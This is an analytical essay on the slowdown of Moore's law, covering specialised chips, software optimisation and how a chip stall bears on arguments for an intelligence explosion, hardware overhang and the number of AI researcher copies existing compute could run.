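Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, argued in *The Death of Moore's Law Will Spur Innovation* (2015) that rapid progress in electronics had held back open hardware, meaning devices whose makers publish the designs and let others modify and copy them. Large companies could develop several generations of a product at once and sell millions of units before the next generation of chips arrived, but small teams couldn't. An earlier version of the argument, *Why the Best Days of Open Hardware are Yet to Come* (2011), noted that a firm selling 10,000 units a month would need eight years to reach a million customers.

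Huang compared ordinary chips with a small team that improves its product each year by 75% of the product's original performance, so the gains don't compound. After t years, the team's product reaches 1 + 0.75t, while ordinary chips reach 2^(t/D), where D is their doubling time in years. Solving for the key points gives the following results.

| Ordinary chips double every | Team's greatest lead | When it occurs | When ordinary chips catch up |
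|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 11% | 10 months | just under 2 years |
| 24 months | 26% | 19 months | 4 years |
| 36 months | 62% | 3 years | almost 9 years |

The team barely has time to launch its product with an 18-month doubling, but has a real business with a 36-month one. Users, however, are worse off under the slower doubling. Three years in, when the team's lead is greatest, its product is 3.25 times as good as at the start. With an 18-month doubling, users would by then have had chips four times as good without the team's help. Huang's calculation is good support for the claim that a slowdown gives small firms a chance, but it doesn't support the claim that technology as a whole would speed up.

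Huang's examples fit this reading. The Arduino, a simple circuit board popular with hobbyists and teachers, had kept virtually the same hardware since 2005, which gave its users time to build up many shared designs. Small Chinese manufacturers known as *shanzhai* had learned the parts of basic mobile phones so well that they moved from copying to inventive designs of their own. Both served users who hardly needed faster chips. These examples show that people can do more with a technology once it stops changing. That benefit is real, but hard to measure on the same scale as computing power.

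Huang also expected slower progress to bring back repair, standard parts and laptops good enough to hand down to one's children. One reader of the blog replied that microwave ovens had stopped improving at least a decade earlier and people still threw them away, because a new one cost little more than a repair. Another pointed out that getting a device approved for mobile networks cost over $40,000, which a small firm has to pay however slowly chips improve. Tom Metro, who summarized the 2015 article for a hardware mailing list, doubted that progress would slow, since rich companies would try to redefine the problem once transistors stopped shrinking. If they succeed, small firms lose the opportunity that slower progress would have given them. Kressel, writing from an investment firm, adds that the most advanced chips now pay off only in products that sell in large numbers. Small firms therefore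 have their best chance with older manufacturing and parts that others have already designed.

The technology columnist Robert X. Cringely had welcomed a slowdown for similar reasons in *Be Absolute For Death* (2001), though he was sure that engineers would find a way to keep Moore's law going. A school desk lasted 25 years and a textbook ten, he wrote, but a computer lasted only three. At the same price, a computer that lasted as long as the desk would cost about an eighth as much per year, and every child could have one. Programmers, used to discarding their work every year or two, might write software that lasted.

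Most of these are reasons to prefer slower progress. Only the point about software is a reason progress could speed up, because work that people keep can accumulate. Cringely doesn't estimate how much work people were throwing away.

### The machines that ordinary chips overtook

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, expects the end of Moore's law to bring "a golden new era of computer architecture" (*The End of Moore's Law*, 2017). A computer's architecture is its overall organization. Nearly all computers use the von Neumann architecture, in which one memory holds both the program and its data, and a processor fetches instructions from it and carries them out in sequence. Brooks argues that Moore's law locked designers into this arrangement. Anyone who tried something different risked falling a few years behind, and by then conventional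 machines would be fast enough to imitate the new idea in software.

Brooks's main historical examples came from his own laboratory. The Lisp Machine was a computer built to run Lisp, then the leading language of AI research, and the Connection Machine spread its work over thousands of simple processors. At least three companies sold machines based on these projects. Japan's fifth-generation computer project tried two other unconventional designs. Brooks writes that all of them failed because conventional computers soon overtook them.

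When Brooks moved to Stanford in 1983, he realized that workstations with ordinary microprocessors, then under development there and at Sun Microsystems, would soon run Lisp faster than the Lisp Machine's special hardware. He wrote a Lisp compiler for them, a program that translates Lisp into the processor's own instructions. In 1984 he and others founded Lucid to compete with the Lisp Machine companies. The compiler was meant as a stopgap, but eight years later Lucid was still using it, on 19 makes of computer.

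This case doesn't test the argument cleanly, because Lucid failed too, and Brooks blames the industry's move from Lisp to the language C. If customers were leaving Lisp anyway, a Lisp Machine with no faster rivals would have lost them as well. Lucid's customers could also run Lisp on ordinary workstations, so Moore's law drove the special hardware off the market but made Lisp itself cheaper to use.

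Other designs failed for reasons that had little to do with the pace of shrinking. Hennessy and Patterson describe Intel's iAPX-432, a 1981 processor that controlled access to memory through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that limit what a program may do with each piece of data. It arrived years late, needed several chips and ran slowly, and Intel dropped it in 1986. Brooks hopes designers will now revisit capabilities, among other ideas, because they could block many of the programming errors that hackers exploit. Itanium, a later processor from Intel and Hewlett Packard, depended on compilers that turned out to be nearly impossible to write. Slower competition would have given both projects more time without solving their technical problems.

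RISC, an approach to processor design that Hennessy and Patterson helped to create, is a large counterexample. In the early 1980s, their groups at Stanford and Berkeley built processors with a small set of simple instructions. Programs needed somewhat more instructions than on a conventional processor, but each instruction took far fewer clock cycles, so RISC chips were about four times as fast. Companies adopted the approach, and for 15 years the fastest microprocessors were RISC designs. Processor performance grew by 22% a year before RISC and 52% a year afterwards. These gains came while transistors were shrinking rapidly, and they depended on the shrinking, which first made it possible to fit a complete 32-bit processor on one chip.

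Graphics processors are another exception, as Brooks acknowledges. They succeeded because games needed far more arithmetic than ordinary processors could supply, and because the graphics chips worked alongside those processors instead of replacing them. In Thompson and Spanuth's terms, they offered a large speed-up and had a large market. Moore's law seems to have discouraged designs with a modest advantage or few buyers, particularly if customers had to give up their existing software. That leaves many ideas to revisit, though fewer than if it had discouraged all new architectures.

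When regular doubling ends, designers no longer have to outrun it, but they also lose a schedule they could rely on. Brooks describes how a company designing a computer could predict two years ahead how much memory, disk space and processor speed its suppliers would offer, and at what price. Everyone could plan around the same schedule, and fewer projects ran into dead ends.

### What specialised chips gain

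Hennessy and Patterson give four reasons why a specialised chip can beat a general one made with the same transistors:

- It can apply one instruction to many numbers at once, where a general processor spends much of its effort on fetching instructions and guessing which will come next.
- It can keep data close to where the arithmetic happens. Reading from even a small on-chip memory can use about 200 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit numbers.
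- It can use shorter numbers when the task doesn't need precision.
- Programmers can write for it in a language made for the task, which makes it easier to see what can run in parallel.

Their main example is Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which has run trained neural networks in the company's data centres since 2015. Its core is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total on every clock cycle. The grid does 65,536 of these operations per cycle, about 100 times as many as a general-purpose processor core can do. Google had aimed for a tenfold improvement. On six common workloads at the company, the TPU was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and used less than half the power, so it did more than 80 times as much work per unit of energy.

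Graphics processors bring similar gains for similar reasons. Thompson and Spanuth compare a typical graphics processor with a typical general-purpose one. The graphics processor runs at about a third of the clock speed but does roughly 100 times as many calculations per cycle, so work that runs fully in parallel should run about 33 times as fast. In 2017 Nvidia reported a speed-up of at least 35 times for AlexNet, a neural network that recognizes images. Nvidia had an interest in reporting a high figure, but this one is close to the 33 calculated from the hardware specifications.

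A factor of 29 is nearly five doublings, or almost ten years of Moore's law at its old pace. Progress at the rate of TSMC's latest step would fall behind that pace by a factor of about 18 per decade, so a gain of 29 would offset the gap for roughly twelve years. Both comparisons assume that density translates directly into speed. But a designer can remove the overheads of a general-purpose processor only once. After that, further gains have to come from better arrangements of the same circuits, more and smaller transistors, or numbers with even fewer bits, which have little room left to shrink.

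It is also unclear how much of these gains the slowdown caused. Deep learning became valuable at about the same time, and it needs enormous amounts of one kind of arithmetic; Patterson described machine learning as "ravenous for computing". A company with Google's workload might have built the TPU even if ordinary processors had still been doubling every two years, because a tenfold advantage would have had 3.6 years of useful life at that pace (see the table above). For smaller markets and smaller advantages, the slowdown is a more convincing explanation.

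### A program made 60,000 times as fast

The best-known estimate of how much speed programmers left unused comes from Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. The "Top" means software, algorithms and hardware architecture, as opposed to the transistors at the bottom. They took one simple task, multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers), and sped up the program in stages on the same computer.

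Hennessy and Patterson report that rewriting the program from Python in C made it 47 times as fast. Python is convenient for programmers, but it interprets each instruction while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the instructions beforehand. Dividing the work among the processor's cores raised the total speedup to 366 times, organizing the data to suit the memory raised it to 6,727, and using instructions that process 16 numbers at once raised it to 62,806. The four steps therefore multiplied the speed by about 47, 7.8, 18.4 and 9.3, respectively.

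FastCode's (2024) teaching version of the experiment breaks the work into smaller steps. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so the standard method takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1× |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 9× |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 18× |
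| Loops reordered to read neighbouring data together | 178 | 6.5× | 118× |
| Compiler's optimisations switched on | 55 | 3.3× | 385× |
| Work divided among the cores | 3.0 | 18× | 6,921× |
| Matrices split into blocks that fit in fast memory | 1.3 | 2.3× | 16,197× |
| Compiler uses instructions for several numbers at once | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272× |
| Programmer chooses those instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,292× |

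The running times support each step, although FastCode's slides give 1.38 for the gain from splitting the matrices and the times imply 2.3. The gain from a step depends on when it is done. Dividing the program among the cores made it 18 times faster here, after the loops had been reordered, but only 7.8 times faster in the original experiment, where it came before the memory improvements. The cores there probably spent much of their time waiting for data.

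A factor of 62,806 is about 16 doublings, or 32 years of Moore's law, but very little of that gain was still available. Intel's ready-made library for matrix arithmetic does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, almost exactly matching FastCode's best version. Most people who multiply large matrices already use such a library, so they had the gain long before anyone measured it. Hennessy and Patterson grant that the example exaggerates the usual gap. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) makes the same objection, that Python is so badly suited to this task that any comparison will look extreme. According to MIT CSAIL, his laboratory, Leiserson blames the waste on habits formed when computing power came easily, but doesn't expect most applications to gain nearly as much.

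Hennessy and Patterson think many programs could still become 100 to 1,000 times as fast, though this is an informed guess and not based on a survey. If they are right, those programs could speed up as much as they would from 13 to 20 years of Moore's law.

Using all the cores and the instructions that process several numbers at once sped up FastCode's version by a factor of about 60. Decades of shrinking had supplied the transistors for those extra cores and circuits, so this part of the gain is a delayed benefit of Moore's law. FastCode's fastest program reaches 42% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed, so better programming could make it at most 2.4 times as fast with the same method on the same chip.

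Steady shrinking discouraged software optimisation in a slightly different way from specialised chip design. New chips replace an old specialised chip, but a well-written program can run on the new chips and benefit from them. Optimising software was therefore pointless mainly where users needed a fixed speed that new chips would soon provide anyway. Brooks agreed with a commenter, a former Intel employee, that much of the race for performance would now move to software, and added that programmers had often left inefficient code alone because waiting made it fast enough. Users who always wanted more speed, such as scientists running large simulations, had reason to optimise all along, so the slowdown changes less for them.

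Code tuned for one chip may not be well tuned for the next. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, returned to the MIT example on newer chips. The program tuned for the old chip took about 0.12 seconds, while code suited to the new one took 0.052, so the old program again wasted more than half of the available speed. Programmers have to repeat part of the tuning for each new design, and a growing variety of specialised chips would add to that work.

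The people who can do this work are scarce and scattered. Leiserson helped organize a 2025 seminar that tried to bring them together, and the resulting report, *Software Performance Engineering*, still called the field a "fragmented discipline". That was five years after the matrix paper and well into the slowdown, so the stronger incentive had not yet produced an organized profession.

### Fast and slow lanes

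Shrinking transistors helped almost everyone who used a computer, often without any effort from them. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains at the Top to be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns. They see the best prospects in large components of computer systems that a single organization controls, presumably because that organization benefits from its own work.

Thompson and Spanuth argue that specialisation could slow progress for users who still rely on general-purpose processors. For decades, better general-purpose processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next generation. They think this cycle has begun to reverse. When processors improve slowly, people replace their computers less often, and those who can switch to specialised chips do so. That leaves less money to improve general-purpose processors, which makes the remaining users more likely to leave too.

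The longer-lived computers that Cringely hoped for are part of this problem. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five to six years, up from four. Americans kept a smartphone for 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. Owners save money, but the industry has less to spend on better chips.

The cost of a leading-edge factory, including the development of its manufacturing process, grew by about 13% a year, while the chip market grew by about 5%. Companies covered the difference partly by taking over the customers of competitors that dropped out. The number of manufacturers with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016, and one of those four then announced that it would not develop the next generation. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that if these trends continued, the market would support only one such manufacturer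 by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They offer this as evidence that the trends could not continue, and that companies would therefore have to introduce new generations more slowly.

"The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology" divides computing into a fast lane, which gets specialized chips, and a slow lane, which stays on general-purpose ones. Work belongs in the fast lane if it runs in parallel, follows a regular pattern, needs little data from memory for each calculation and tolerates low precision. Neural networks meet all four conditions. Databases do not, although many companies would buy a database chip if one worked well. Scientists with unusual calculations may be too small a market to justify a chip, and so may anyone whose methods change quickly. Thousands of small users might together justify one but have no practical way to organize the purchase.

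There are partial remedies. Cloud companies can pay for specialised chips and rent them out, which solves the coordination problem. Users can also rework their methods to suit a chip that someone else has paid for, as deep-learning researchers did with graphics processors. Neither remedy helps with a calculation that is unsuited to specialised hardware. The backward cycle is the less certain part of the argument, because all kinds of chips can use the same factories. Money spent on specialised chips still helps to pay for better manufacturing, which also benefits general-purpose processors. Those processors mainly lose spending on their own design.

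In *The Golden Age of Computer Architecture?* (2019), Yale Patt, a computer architect at the University of Texas, called most talk of a golden age "mindless hype". He expects accelerators, chips that take over part of a program's work, to play a big role. But he thinks architecture can supply only part of the improvement, because a good accelerator also requires changes to the algorithm, the program and the compiler. Programs written for the best accelerators can't be moved to other machines, which most companies find unacceptable. Patt also rejects the idea that the von Neumann design is finished, because accelerators need ordinary processors to control them.

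Hennessy and Patterson had acknowledged much of this. They wanted teams that combine knowledge of applications, languages, compilers and chips, and they described the balance between portability and efficiency as an open research problem. They proposed that programmers describe what they want in a specialised language and that software translate it for each chip. One such system already translated neural networks written in Google's TensorFlow for both graphics processors and TPUs. They also pointed out that a researcher could order 100 small test chips for $14,000. Trying out an idea is therefore cheap, but a product on leading-edge technology still costs tens of millions.

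Patt proposes better tools, better education and a willingness to ignore the economics when the goal is important enough, such as curing cancer or predicting tsunamis. Despite the rhetoric, the two sides disagree mostly about how hard the work will be, since Patt also sees good reason for hope. But if each advance requires several kinds of experts to work together, progress will depend on how fast such teams can form, and a stronger incentive will speed that up only gradually.

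### Why the gains don't add up to an explosion

Hennessy and Patterson forecast a "Cambrian explosion" of novel architectures, named after the period about 540 million years ago when most major groups of animals appeared. The phrase refers to the variety of designs. A hundred competing designs for the same task don't make computing a hundred times better, and Hennessy and Patterson expected the market to settle which, if any, would survive. They predicted improvement as rapid as in the last golden age, this time in cost, energy use and security as well as performance. Performance grew by 52% a year in that period, doubling about every 20 months, so even this optimistic forecast is a return to the earlier exponential growth.

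Brooks is bolder but less specific. He thought a completely new kind of computer might appear within five to ten years, and that after thirty more years of development it might do things that would look like magic in 2017. He compares this with how a smartphone would have looked to him fifty years earlier. But steady exponential growth produced the smartphone, so the comparison doesn't call for anything faster. (A later section takes up what actually happened to computing after these forecasts.)

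A one-off gain can look like steady progress or like an explosion, depending on how fast it is adopted. If designers spread the TPU's factor of 29 over ten years, performance would grow by 40% a year and double about every two years, which is hard to tell apart from Moore's law. If programmers instead made all the world's software 1,000 times as fast, the top of Hennessy and Patterson's range, within five years, speed would double every six months. That is four times as often as under Moore's law, and many people would call it an explosion. It would end by the sixth year, because software that already runs close to the hardware's limit can't be sped up that much again.

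Engineers kept Moore's law going by finding new sources of progress as old ones ran out, and they might do the same with architectures and software. This is the best reason not to assume that the gains known today are all that remain. However, shrinking had an unusual advantage, in that the same kind of step worked again and again and improved nearly every chip. A specialised design helps one class of work, and the designer of the next one largely has to start again. A succession of such gains could sustain steady exponential growth in the applications that get specialised chips, but growth would accelerate only if the gains came faster and faster.

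A technological explosion requires the feedback described in the previous section. The waiting argument gives no reason to expect that feedback, because human designers and programmers still do the work. AI is the most plausible source of it, since chips like the TPU run neural networks that can help write software and design further chips. The slowdown contributed indirectly by helping to make specialised chips worth building, but any acceleration would come from what AI does with them.

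## How a stall in chips changes two older arguments for an intelligence explosion

Several early arguments for an intelligence explosion assumed that computers would keep improving. In one, AIs design the chips they run on, so each better chip makes them work faster. In another, computing power builds up for years before someone writes the software for human-level AI, which can then run in thousands of copies. If chips stalled before human-level AI arrived, the AIs in the first argument would have no faster chips to move to, and in the second, less computing power would have built up by the time the software was written. But today's AI systems take far more compute to train than to run, so the hardware used to train one can run many copies of it, even if chips stop improving.

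### Researchers who run on their own chips

In the speed argument, as in the earlier model of artificial researchers who keep Moore's law going, each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. The whole series therefore takes twice as long as the first doubling, so if the first takes two years, the series ends after four.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls this a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion because a faster designer isn't necessarily a cleverer one. Either explosion could happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other. If each generation of designers also made its successor 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but doubts that human thinking is close to the physical limits.

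Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration rather than the usual expected slowdown. The law is stated in calendar years, but the argument depends on reading it as a law about years of work. The two are the same only while people, who think at a constant speed, do the work.

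Both accounts go back to Solomonoff, although the equations in his original essay describe growing numbers of researchers, not faster ones. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. Then

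dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first equation, a given budget adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. With R at 0.1, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to less than five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to just over 21. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations eventually fail, but still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

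Solomonoff named the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption. If x stays at 1, the second equation no longer applies and c = 1 + Rt. With R at 0.1, the community is only 2.1 times its original size after 11 years. A slowdown matters much less than a complete stall. If the human community needed 12 years to halve the cost of computing instead of four, c would become infinite after about 22 years instead of 11.

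This calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, though. It assumes that a given number of researchers always halves the cost in the same time, however advanced the technology already is. If progress in chips has slowed because each improvement now takes more research, the second equation is wrong whatever the value of A.

Solomonoff needed the cost of computing to halve only every four years. The peak 16-bit speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every two years up to 2025, so by that measure the stall has not happened and his assumption has held up well. However, Nvidia got part of this gain from shorter numbers and matrix circuits, which it can't repeat indefinitely. Solomonoff knew that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He foresaw several more, but admitted he had only faith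 that others would follow.

The version with faster researchers is harder to defend. Clock speeds levelled off around 2005, five years before Chalmers wrote, and most later gains came from doing more calculations in parallel. Engineers can speed up one artificial researcher by spreading its work over many circuits, but past some point extra hardware only lets them run more researchers.

Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns ever more matter into computers of the same quality. A stall in chip technology blocks only the inward kind, because people or robots can still build more of the same chips. Hutter thinks that with a fixed amount of computing power, an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" even if algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this, and advocates of the software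 loop believe the opposite.

### When the stall comes

How long a stall lasts depends on who is doing the research. Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a hypothetical case in which chips stagnate from 2020 until a hard-won breakthrough that takes ten years of work. Human researchers would make the breakthrough in 2030, but software researchers running 64 times as fast as a human brain would do the same work in about eight weeks.

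In Yudkowsky's notation, y is the amount of time the researchers have experienced and e^y is the speed of their computers, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. During a stall, the speed stays constant while y keeps growing, and the acceleration resumes afterward. The example requires everything else to speed up too, including the factories, the robots that do the experiments and the market that pays for the chips. Yudkowsky says the example isn't "the tiniest bit realistic". If robots or measuring instruments were the limit, their speed would have to replace the computers' speed in the equation.

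The actual slowdown began while people still did nearly all the research, so nobody could work through it at 64 times human speed. This is the worst time for a stall under the speed argument, because the loop must already be running to shorten research time.

Later advocates mostly stopped relying on hardware trends. Yudkowsky had stated the speed argument in 1996, but by 2008 he was calling Moore's law a red herring, and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defended the idea of an intelligence explosion but said they were not assuming that Moore's law would continue.

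### How much chip design depended on faster computers

One of Yudkowsky's regular critics argued that Moore's law had always reinforced itself, because engineers use computers to design computers. If so, a stall would make itself worse, since engineers without better computers would be slower to design better chips.

To test this, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers either computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or sealed computers from 2018, which they could use but not study. He guessed that "not all that much happens" in either case. The doubling time might go from 18 months to 19 with the old machines, or to 17 with the new ones. He said he didn't work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him.

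A former Intel engineer who signed himself Jed explained in the comments that the slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and that engineers find these paths with physical simulations. Better simulations let engineers leave smaller safety margins, but they usually require more computing power. Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea Intel relied so heavily on simulating physics.

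Intel's figures support Jed on the importance of computing. Intel (2024) reports that it had more than 390,000 servers for about 120,000 employees, and that its design engineers need significantly more computing capacity for each new generation of chips. It also reports that these engineers run more than 273 million jobs a week, some of which take days. These figures show that the engineers use a lot of computing, but not how much progress would slow if they had less of it.

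Jed's estimate also weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. The estimate is about designing a chip, but the number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the manufacturing process. Developing a process takes many physical experiments, and Jed was unsure whether computers from the future would help much with those. He thought Intel would use the extra computing power to try more radical designs, such as chips with far more internal parallelism, which would be valuable but wouldn't speed up Moore's law.

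Jed also mentioned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Each generation of computers was just powerful enough to design the next in the usual time. Faster computers may therefore have been needed to keep up the old pace, without ever causing progress to accelerate.

The end of rising clock speeds was a partial test of Jed's argument that Intel couldn't easily replace fast processors with a larger number of slow ones, because software that uses many processors is hard to write and harder to change. Another commenter pointed out that, if Jed was right, Moore's law should falter once single processors stopped getting faster. But density kept growing for years after 2005, at close to the old rate by some measures. Either the speed of single processors mattered less than Jed thought, or engineers learned to spread their simulations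 over many processors, as he himself expected they would for the next decade.

Faster computers therefore did help engineers design better chips, but the effect was probably weak, at least on density. Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because running the engineers themselves on chips 64 times as fast would speed up all their thinking, while a faster tool speeds up only part of their work.

### Hardware that waits for software

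AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes an overhang as already having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software, so that there can be many such systems as soon as there is one. If the software comes before hardware is that plentiful, the first powerful systems are expensive and stay rare for a while.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responds to a popular forecast that computing power greater than a human brain's will become cheap within a few decades, the software will follow within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. The weak step is from cheap hardware to software. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown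 twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights that have to come one after another. He wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working for ten.

If hardware is the limit, someone builds human-level AI as soon as they can afford enough computing power. The first system uses most of its owner's hardware, leaving little for more copies, so the supply of hardware at first limits growth. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving past the point where it could run a human-level system. Whoever then works out the software can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed, and reported that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck.

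Suppose that a given budget buys just enough computing power for one human-level system, but the software takes another 20 years to develop. If the price-performance of chips doubles every two years, the same budget will then buy enough for about 1,000 systems. If it doubles every 12 years, the budget will buy enough for about three, and if it stalls, for one. Total compute can still grow during a stall, because companies keep buying chips and old ones don't become obsolete. But the surplus of computing power will be smaller than if chips had kept improving.

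| What limits AI | Chips keep improving | Chips stall |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AI arrives early, and its growth at first follows the improvement in chips | AI arrives later, and its growth at first follows the number of chips people can buy |
| Software | AI arrives late and finds a very large surplus of compute | AI arrives just as late but finds a smaller surplus |

So the stall itself doesn't cause an explosion in either case. Sandberg thought it hard to make a coherent case for an intelligence explosion that is both late and smooth, since a late one would come with a large hardware overhang. A stall makes that case coherent. If chips stop improving before they are good enough, AI will depend on more chips, more money or more efficient software, and it could arrive late without an overhang.

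Under Moore's law, a joule of energy produced more machine intelligence every year. *Limits of Superintelligence* (2016) argues that this has ended, apart from gains in software, and that industrial output now limits progress in AI. The essay overstates the stall, because chips are still becoming more efficient, as the power savings of TSMC's "2 nm" process show.

Sandberg worried enough about a late, sudden explosion to mention deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, though he asked who would want to do that. Engineering difficulties have since slowed it somewhat anyway. Others concluded instead that AI should be built quickly, while it still needed most of the world's computers. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes this argument and rejects it as suicidal because nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe.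 Slower progress in chips also weakens the case for haste, since each year of waiting adds less to the surplus of computing power.

### Why today's AI has a surplus anyway

The choice between a hardware limit and a software limit fits current AI poorly. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and models have become more capable as developers have used more compute for training. Better software often helps substantially only at large scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of training compute but fairly small ones when there is little. They add that estimates of how much progress came from software alone may be too high, because hardware and software have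 advanced together.

There is also no large stock of idle AI chips that a breakthrough could put to use. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, with 44% running models and the rest training models or doing experiments. OpenAI's spending on compute had more than doubled in a year, from $6 billion to $13 billion, so its hardware was growing mainly because it bought more.

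AI companies could still get some more chips by diverting them from other owners. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they had acquired all the rest, they would have had three to five times as much. That is about two doublings, compared with the ten in the example of software that arrives 20 years late.

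This looks like Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which the first human-level AI has little compute left over for copies. But he compared the cost of running a system with what its owner could afford, and left out the cost of creating it. Training a language model takes far more compute than running one copy. If a training run processes 10 trillion words in three months, its chips process about 77 million words a minute. Epoch AI puts the speed of human thought at around 380 words a minute, so the chips process text about as fast as 200,000 people think. When training ends, the owner can use those chips to run copies.

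Other calculations give higher numbers. devrandom (2024) argues in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that if a language model reached human-level generality, the hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at once. In a toy example from *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the training chips run the finished model 40 million times a second. Each run of a language model produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI equates a working day of human thought with about 240,000 tokens, or 8.3 a second, so 40 million a second would match almost five million people.

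A stall in chips doesn't remove this surplus, because it comes from the ratio between the compute needed to train the system and the compute needed to run one copy. A developer with slower chips would have to train for longer or buy more chips, but would still have enough compute to run a great many copies. A shortage of hardware can therefore delay human-level AI even if hardware is plentiful once that AI exists. The surplus would shrink if the system needed long reasoning for each problem, because every copy would then use more compute.

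The jump also need not be sudden. Developers already run huge numbers of copies of each new model, and models have taken over research tasks a few at a time. The jump would be sudden only if models gained the last missing abilities at the same time.

### How many researchers existing chips could run

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could support about seven million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks AI could already do, and GPT-5, the model it was based on, couldn't do everything a human employee does.

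Epoch AI first estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day. OpenAI's chips for running models could do about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate starts from about four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each and adds a quarter for other uses, which gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion. It then divided this by the number of tokens that replace one person's working day, which it estimated both from the speed of human thought and from software tasks on which researchers had timed people. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens on those tasks for each hour of human work.

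Chan and colleagues adapted this method to AI research. They treated the number of tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks as equivalent to one researcher's day.

| Estimate | Tokens produced per day | Tokens per human working day | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by speed of thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, by software tasks | 19 trillion | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
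| Chan and colleagues, by AI research tasks | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |

Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 to 200 million, allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. They conclude that a single developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. This depends on a large, stated assumption that AI with the abilities of an expert researcher would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. Because it borrows Epoch AI's method, the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

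The conclusion can hold even if the estimate is off by a fairly large factor. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as many tokens for a day's work, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000, still far more than any company's research staff. Only a factor of several thousand would bring the number down to the size of today's teams. A factor that large is possible, but a future system would have to be much larger than GPT-5 and also think for much longer.

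Estimates based on the human brain are much lower. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, which is very uncertain, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 brains. That is still ten times the artificial community of 10,000 that Solomonoff thought would match the world's computer scientists. By this measure, the hardware he was waiting for already existed in 2025, but no AI system could yet do all of a computer scientist's work.

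It is much harder to say what millions of artificial researchers would achieve. If Sandberg was right that research depends on insights that come one after another, most of these researchers would have to wait for someone else's result. Solomonoff, by contrast, argued in an afterthought to his essay that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share their thoughts in full detail, while human scientists have to compress theirs into words. Copies of today's AI models fall somewhere in between, since they share everything they learned in training but mostly communicate in text. Artificial researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips.

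Even in the best case, putting all these copies to work would increase research labour only once. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of copies would keep growing only if they made their own software more efficient.

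## AI that improves AI software on fixed hardware

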